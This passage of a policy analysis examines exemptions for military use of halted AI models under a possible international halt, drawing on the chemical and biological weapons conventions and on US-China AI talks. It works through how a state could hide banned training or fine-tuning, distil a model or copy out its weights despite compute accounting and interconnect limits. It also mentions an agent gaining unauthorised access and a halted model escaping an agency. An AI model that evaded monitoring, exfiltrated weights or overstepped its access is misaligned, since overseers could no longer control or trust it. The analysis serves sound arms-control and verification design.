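A list of dangerous chemicals can also fall out of date. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on Schedule 1, although the general ban on chemical weapons covered it. Members expanded the schedule in 2019, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) confirms that this was the schedule's first amendment since the convention took effect 22 years earlier. An AI agreement that named the halted models would need far more frequent updates, as well as a general rule for models not yet listed.

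### The exception for law enforcement

Governments have disagreed most about the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police forces in most countries use tear gas, and 137 members had declared riot control agents by the end of 2024. The convention does not limit the size of these stocks. Article I only bars members from using them "as a method of warfare".

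The word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. One common explanation is that negotiators wanted to allow executions by lethal injection. Some governments read the exception as also letting police sedate people with drugs that act on the brain. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Critics of the broad reading feared that armies would develop such drugs under the pretext of policing and later use them in war. In December 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, its members voted that using these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception. Russia opposed the decision.

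In 2024 OPCW laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil that Ukraine had collected from a trench near the front line. The OPCW team didn't say who had used it. A Ukrainian or Russian police force could lawfully own the same grenade, so possession alone doesn't prove a violation, and an investigator has to establish where and how somebody used it.

The same thing could happen with a halted AI model if police could use it on easier terms than soldiers. Some agencies, such as the FBI, both investigate crimes and carry out counter-intelligence against foreign governments. An exemption for the FBI's criminal investigations would need separate accounts and records, or the bureau could also use the model for counter-intelligence without anyone outside noticing.

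### A protective purpose with no number

The Biological Weapons Convention separates permitted work from banned work by purpose alone. As quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins unless the kind and amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines. The convention doesn't specify how much agent a vaccine laboratory may hold, and no member has to open such a laboratory to foreign inspectors. Members have agreed to exchange yearly reports covering their biodefence programmes, but this commitment isn't legally binding and many governments don't send the reports. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

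The Soviet Union helped write the biological weapons convention and joined it, but broke it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme expanded from the early 1970s, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued. Russia then agreed to visits by American and British experts, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never let the experts into its main military laboratories.

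Soviet scientists were making biological weapons, which the convention banned on any reading, so the vague exception didn't cause the violation. A government willing to hide such a programme would probably have ignored a numerical cap as well. But the exception gave the scientists good cover, because a vaccine factory is legal and uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. The lack of inspection also fed Soviet suspicion of the United States. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. He toured American sites in December 1991 and concluded that they weren't.

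On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three classified American projects that looked suspicious. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, and tested how well it worked. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It had made only harmless microbes there. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified bacterium that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

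The officials responsible called all three projects defensive, and no public evidence shows that they were preparing an attack. The vaccine test fits the protective exception fairly well if the quantity was small, and the Nevada factory made no dangerous agent. The bomblet is much harder to defend legally, because the protective exception belongs to the clause on biological agents. A separate clause bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed for hostile use and has no such exception. Some officials in the Clinton administration had argued that the bomblet test went too far.

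Critics objected to the secrecy as much as to the work. The United States had left the projects out of its yearly reports to the convention's other members. Six weeks before the disclosure, it had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections, partly because it said inspections would put national security information at risk. Inspectors could probably have cleared at least the Nevada project. Without inspections, other governments had only the word of the agencies involved, which the United States would hardly have accepted from Russia or Iran.

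The lack of an inspectorate also makes false accusations hard to settle, because no trusted body can clear a country that has done nothing wrong. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. The Council rejected the request, with only Russia and China in favour.

### A capped allowance for a halted model

A halt agreement could borrow most of the chemical allowance almost clause by clause.

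| Chemical Weapons Convention | Version for a halted model |
|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | One declared data centre, with the only copy of the weights that the government may use |
| At most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals | At most 1,000 chips |
| Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes | Listed uses, such as finding and repairing flaws in the government's own software |
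| A forecast before each year and an account after it | The same, with logs of the model's use open to inspection |
| Limits on the size of reaction vessels | No further training, including fine-tuning |

The declarations would transfer best to a halted AI model. A government can state where the model runs, how many chips it uses and what it is used for without revealing the findings. Rival states have exchanged equally sensitive facts about nerve agents for almost 30 years.

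The number of chips would limit how much work an agency could do. At the theoretical top speed of H100s, 1,000 chips could run the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples fast enough to produce about 500 answers per second, each 1,000 tokens long, or 43 million a day. A smaller cap might well be enough for repairing software. But a cap that allows useful work doesn't prevent further training. The same 1,000 chips could in principle finish the small fine-tuning job described earlier, at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, in ten minutes, and even 16 chips could do it within half a day. The ban on training would therefore need a separate way to detect violations.

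The ban would also have to cover how the model's answers are used. An engineer can use them to train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation, whereas nerve agent in a sealed test chamber doesn't help anyone make more of it. At top speed, the site would produce 100 million tokens, the amount in the same fine-tuning example, in less than four minutes. Nobody at the declared site would have trained anything, and the second model could be in another building.

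Copying would be even harder to control, because inspectors can't account for a file as they do for nerve agent or uranium. Using a single facility would at least leave only one place to guard. A slow outgoing connection, the equivalent of a small reaction vessel, would give limited protection because it would still have to carry the model's answers. At four bytes per token, the answers from 1,000 chips would amount to two megabytes a second, and a connection that fast could carry out the whole one-terabyte file in about six days. Lowering the chip cap would allow a slower connection, but wouldn't stop an employee from copying the file to a portable drive.

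The logs, by contrast, would reveal too much. A complete record would show foreign inspectors which government networks had flaws and which flaws were still open. An agreement could let foreign inspectors see the number of requests and the hours of chip use, and leave the text of the requests to a domestic court or watchdog. That would protect the secrets but make it harder for the inspectors to check what the model was used for. A large quantity of a chemical is itself evidence of a bad purpose, but a large number of requests to a model is not, since repairing a network and attacking one can take the same work.

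The agency could give outsiders some evidence that the site does defensive work by regularly reporting the flaws it finds to software makers, who usually publish their repairs. The published repairs wouldn't show whether the agency had kept other flaws for itself.

The list of permitted uses would need a clear rule for defensive work like the CIA's work on a bomblet. A defender can learn a lot by having a halted model attack a copy of the defender's network, but another government that discovered the exercise could easily mistake it for a rehearsal of a real attack. The agreement could permit such tests only on simulated networks at the declared site and require the agency to announce them in its yearly forecast. Other governments would then learn about the tests from the agency before a defector or a newspaper revealed them.

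## How an exemption affects other states' trust in a halt

A capped allowance would let foreign inspectors see how many chips a military site has, but perhaps not what the agency asks the model to do. Other governments would have to guess the rest, both before joining a halt and while taking part in it. An exempt site could hide forbidden training, and its owner would gain a military advantage while other states complied with the halt. States might also race to finish a capable model before the halt began, and the exempt agencies might then press for better models.

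### A banned training run inside an exempt site

From outside, a data centre that runs a halted model looks much like one that trains a new model, because both hold the same chips, draw power and give off heat. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from permitted use because much of it is ordinary inference.

A banned run could also be quick. The H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the training ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP and lets an owner keep up to 16 chips undeclared.

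- One chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 4 × 10¹⁴, operations per second.
- A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴), or 2.5 × 10⁹, chip-seconds.
- Sixteen chips need 2.5 × 10⁹ ÷ 16 seconds, or about five years. (The two years given earlier for 16 chips corresponds to running them at full peak speed.)
- A thousand chips need 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

The calculation assumes that all the chips work on the run full time, that none fail, and that 1,000 chips work together as efficiently as 16. Under those assumptions, a state could secretly complete a banned run within a month on an uninspected military cluster of 1,000 chips. If half the chips do the cluster's declared work, the run takes two months. With servers and cooling, 1,000 H100s need perhaps 1.5 megawatts, which many military bases could supply without attracting attention.

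The best reply is that a training run of this size, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's, isn't very dangerous by itself. The same cluster would need nine and a half years to repeat the hypothetical trillion-weight model's run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish that run in a month, a government would need 120,000 chips, which would be hard to hide.

An exempt agency already has the halted model, so it could build on that instead of starting from nothing. The draft caps further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 chips would reach in under three days. Rivals would therefore have more reason to fear that the agency was secretly improving the halted model than building a new one.

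### What inspectors could check at a secret site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, gives inspectors two separate tasks, to confirm that known data centres account for all their work and to confirm that no hidden data centres exist. An exemption interferes with the first task even if inspectors do the second perfectly. The paper also covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, to spare smaller users intrusive checks. A 29-day run on 1,000 chips would fall below that scale.

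Counting chips is the verification method closest to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for covert data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and the data centres may be hard to detect. Inspectors could immediately start visiting sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Servers around the world could also verify a chip's location remotely by timing its replies, so inspectors would not have to visit an intelligence agency. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

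Counting chips doesn't show how they are used. To check that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the site keeps a register of its work, inspectors check the register, and the owner shows that too few unaccounted-for chip-hours remain for a violation. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, and a 1,000-chip site has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year. An agency could therefore account honestly for 92% of its computing time and still have enough left for one banned run, so inspectors could not rule out such a run if the agency were allowed to keep even a tenth of its work off the register.

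Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from outside signs such as power use. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a well-resourced state, which can disguise its work. Recognising training this way might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of work looks like on those chips, but an intelligence agency would probably refuse that access.

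Restricting the connections between chips suits a military site better. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a written answer contains very little data. Inspectors could divide the site into groups of chips (Scher and Thiergart give 128 per group as an example), with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access and monitoring but would never see the agency's code.

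At the speed assumed above, a single group of 128 chips could still complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about seven and a half months. A group of 16 would take five years and could still hold the trillion-weight model, so smaller groups would make more sense at an exempt site. Smaller groups wouldn't prevent fine-tuning, since 16 chips can do 10²² FLOP in 18 days. The restriction would also weaken over time, because engineers are getting better at training over slow connections.

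The methods that would protect secrets best are the least ready. One method would rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak it, but Scher and Thiergart call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues describe devices that both sides would examine before installing them. Some would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work, while others would measure power use to estimate the total computation. Many of these devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

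Newer work doesn't suggest the problem is solved. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, on the blog amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development, a request that implies the tools weren't available. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements would require further research and testing.

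Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. At a classified site, these conditions favour a cheating state, because the agency selects its staff for loyalty, tells as few people as possible and can prosecute anyone who talks. Inspectors could also interview the staff, but the staff might lie successfully.

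Governments can also spy on each other, as they already do. This requires no agreement, but Baker and colleagues point out that other countries would struggle to verify the results. Kenya or Brazil, for example, would have to decide whether to believe an American claim about a Chinese base without seeing the evidence. Spying would probably work better against a cluster of 120,000 chips than against 1,000 chips in a basement.

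An exemption also makes a refusal to admit inspectors harder to interpret. In nuclear inspections, other states can presume that a government that blocks inspectors is breaking the rules, and Baker and colleagues suggest a similar presumption for AI. If an agreement lets military sites turn inspectors away, an honest intelligence service and a cheating one will both do so, and inspectors will learn nothing from either refusal. Drafters could preserve the presumption by exempting the content of the service's work from inspection but not the chips, their connections or their hours of use.

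### A lead that the halt would preserve

Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. An exemption for one country's armed forces would put other states at that disadvantage even if everyone obeyed the rules. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists potential military benefits in intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, and command and control, among other areas.

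A halt could also make the exempt state's advantage last longer. Without one, competitors can catch up, as open-weight models have done within months in cyber ability. A global halt would stop the followers as well as the leader, so the exempt state's military could have a better model than its rivals for as long as the halt lasted.

China would have particular reason to object to a US exemption. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the United States has the advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects to catch up gives up more by stopping than one that does not. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, said Washington seems to want both countries to manage the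 risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point when he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Supporters of an exemption can argue that both sides should have one. If each army keeps its own halted model, neither has to disarm alone, and each can retaliate if the other uses its model to attack. An equal exemption is also easier to justify at home. But the side with the better halted model would benefit more, and each additional army that keeps a model creates another place where it could misbehave or a thief could copy it.

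The advantage may also shrink even if the agreement does nothing to limit it. A model that nobody improves can find only certain kinds of software flaws, and defenders will gradually repair many of those. This would reduce the model's value for cyberattacks more than its value for reading intercepted messages, which a rival can't do much to prevent.

Supporters' more basic argument is that the great powers may sign nothing without an exemption. Current politics makes this plausible. According to VOA, President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If no government will accept a halt that binds its army, the realistic alternative to a halt with an exemption is no halt, and rivals would face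 both armies' newest models.

That argument supports some exemption, but it doesn't settle how large the exemption should be or whether inspectors may enter the site. A government also has a reason to claim that it can't sign without generous terms, since it loses nothing by saying so and may get a better deal. The chemical and biological weapons conventions are evidence that great powers will sometimes give up a whole class of weapons and keep only protective work.

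### Racing to finish before the halt begins

If armies may keep whatever models exist on the starting date, every government with a frontier developer has a reason to get a better model before then. Negotiations could make this worse by giving advance warning. If governments sign an agreement in January that takes effect in July, a cluster of 120,000 H100s could complete about six training runs of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in between, or one run six times as large. If governments used the time this way, the halt would begin with more dangerous models than those that prompted it.

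Developers would also have little time to test these last models. A laboratory that finished training in June might normally spend months looking for bad behaviour and correcting it. Under the halt, it could no longer do corrective training without permission, and the army would be left with the version from June. States without a frontier developer could still race by stealing a copy before governments tightened security.

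Supporters of an exemption can reply that governments would race before any halt, because stored weights would still be useful when the halt ended or collapsed, even if no army could use them in the meantime. An exemption adds to that incentive by allowing immediate use, but removing it wouldn't end the race. A sudden halt after a serious incident would also leave less time to prepare, although a government that expected such an incident might keep a strong model in reserve.

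Drafters could reduce the incentive by stopping large training runs when the agreement is signed instead of when it takes effect. They could also attach a list of exempt models and close it before negotiations became public. A cutoff in the past, like the nuclear treaty's, would also work, but armies would object to keeping only outdated models. Stopping large runs at signature seems the most practical option, because governments wouldn't have to prove exactly when they finished a model.

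### Agencies that come to want upgrades

A halted model becomes less useful with age because its training text doesn't cover software, weapons or slang that appeared after the text was collected. An agency can supply new documents with each request without training the model, but that won't fix a tendency to refuse legitimate work or a flaw in how the model uses tools. As the Claude case showed, the developer has to train a new version to fix such faults.

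The agency would therefore have good practical reasons to ask for more training. It might first ask to correct a dangerous fault, then to improve performance in one language, and later argue that a rival's improvements require a stronger model. It would also have most of the relevant evidence. If the head of an intelligence service says in a classified briefing that the current model missed an attack, few legislators can check whether a newer one would have caught it. American agencies already have instructions to adopt the most advanced models without delay, so they could request upgrades without changing their culture.

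Other governments would see only some of this and might reasonably treat any upgrade as a sign that the halt no longer bound the exempt state. If they demanded upgrades of their own, both sides would resume training military models, which would be the hardest for outsiders to monitor.

An agency with an exemption might lobby for permission to upgrade its model, but it might also support the halt, which prevents anyone from surpassing that model. If training resumed, foreign competitors could catch up. Agencies without an exemption would also lobby, and they might oppose the halt itself rather than ask for an upgrade. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and the answer probably depends on whether the agency thinks it is ahead. An agreement could at least prevent the agency from approving its own upgrades by requiring the other parties' consent for any training of an exempt model,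 except supervised repair of dangerous faults.

### An invented example with two states

The countries and numbers in this example are invented. Aria and Borland have both joined a halt, and Aria has the stronger AI industry. Borland stays only if it values the risk reduction from the halt more than the advantage it concedes to Aria, and it scores both in points.

With no military use of halted models, Borland values the risk reduction at 100 points. It concedes 20 points because the halt preserves Aria's existing lead. Aria then gets an exemption to run its halted model on *x* thousand chips, under inspection. Each thousand chips gives Aria a military advantage that costs Borland 6 points. It also reduces the safety benefit by 2 points, because the model might misbehave or someone might steal it. Borland stays if:

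100 − 2*x* > 20 + 6*x*

This is true when *x* is less than 10, so Borland tolerates 9,000 chips but leaves at 10,000. The table shows what happens when the terms change.

| Terms of the exemption | Risk reduction | Advantage conceded | Borland's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No exemption | 100 | 20 | Stays |
| Aria runs 8,000 inspected chips | 84 | 68 | Stays |
| Aria runs 12,000 inspected chips | 76 | 92 | Leaves |
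| Aria runs 8,000 chips without inspection | 54 | 68 | Leaves |
| Aria runs 8,000 inspected chips after racing before the halt | 84 | 88 | Leaves |
| Aria runs 8,000 inspected chips and upgrades its model | 84 | 92 | Leaves |
| Both run 8,000 inspected chips | 68 | 36 | Stays |

Without inspection, Borland subtracts 30 points for the chance of secret training, whatever the site's size, because 1,000 chips are enough for a banned run in a month. The maximum Borland will tolerate falls from just under 10,000 chips to just under 6,250. Racing before the halt adds 20 points to Aria's lead, and an upgrade raises Borland's loss from 6 points per thousand chips to 9.

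Equal exemptions can be stable in this example, but only up to a limit. When both countries have one, Borland recovers 4 of the 6 points it loses per thousand chips by using its own, weaker model. But the risk from the models themselves doubles to 4 points, because two armies now run them. Borland stays in the halt as long as each country runs fewer than about 13,300 chips. Even if the two models were equally good and fully offset each other, Borland would leave at 20,000 chips, because the exemptions would have removed too much of the halt's benefit.

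Suppose also that Aria's generals will block the agreement unless they can use at least 5,000 chips. With inspection, a deal is then possible for any exemption from 5,000 to just under 10,000 chips, but without it the range is only 5,000 to 6,250. Inspection makes an agreement easier to reach because it lets Borland accept a larger exemption.

Real governments can't measure these things in points, and they often won't know how many chips a rival's army is using. They would also be divided internally over how dangerous AI is. A government that valued the risk reduction at 200 points could accept a much larger exemption than Borland does, and one that valued it at 15 wouldn't join a halt even if it had no exemption.

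### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they haven't negotiated a halt. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where China announced them as a formal result and the United States did not issue a matching statement. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

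President Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. The Chinese text made the same commitments but called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". Neither side planned to restrict development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

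The two governments still have to decide which incidents they would report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

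The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a halted model escaped from an exempt agency. But the agency would have to let its government admit that the agency had been running the model, and perhaps where. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), however, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on an existing military hotline during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

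On 10 or 11 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. That could help them agree on a halt trigger, since each would at least know how the other measures danger. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place separately from the leaders' next meeting.

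Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's published account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

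Bessent's version goes further than the understanding that President Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But his version does not define "involved". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once. In a proposal published before the September summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they couldn't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed his proposal when AsiaOne reported it.

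Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about their content or when the two governments would negotiate them. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

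None of these arrangements includes verification. Lonergan compares the September arrangements with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, but points out that they are not arms control and have no means of checking or enforcing compliance. Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the November understanding would work.

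Neither arrangement limits the military use of any particular model. If a developer halted a model, an American or Chinese cyber command could still run it on any number of chips, and could satisfy the November understanding by having a human commander approve each major operation. The command wouldn't need an exemption, because no agreement between the two countries yet restricts what it may use.
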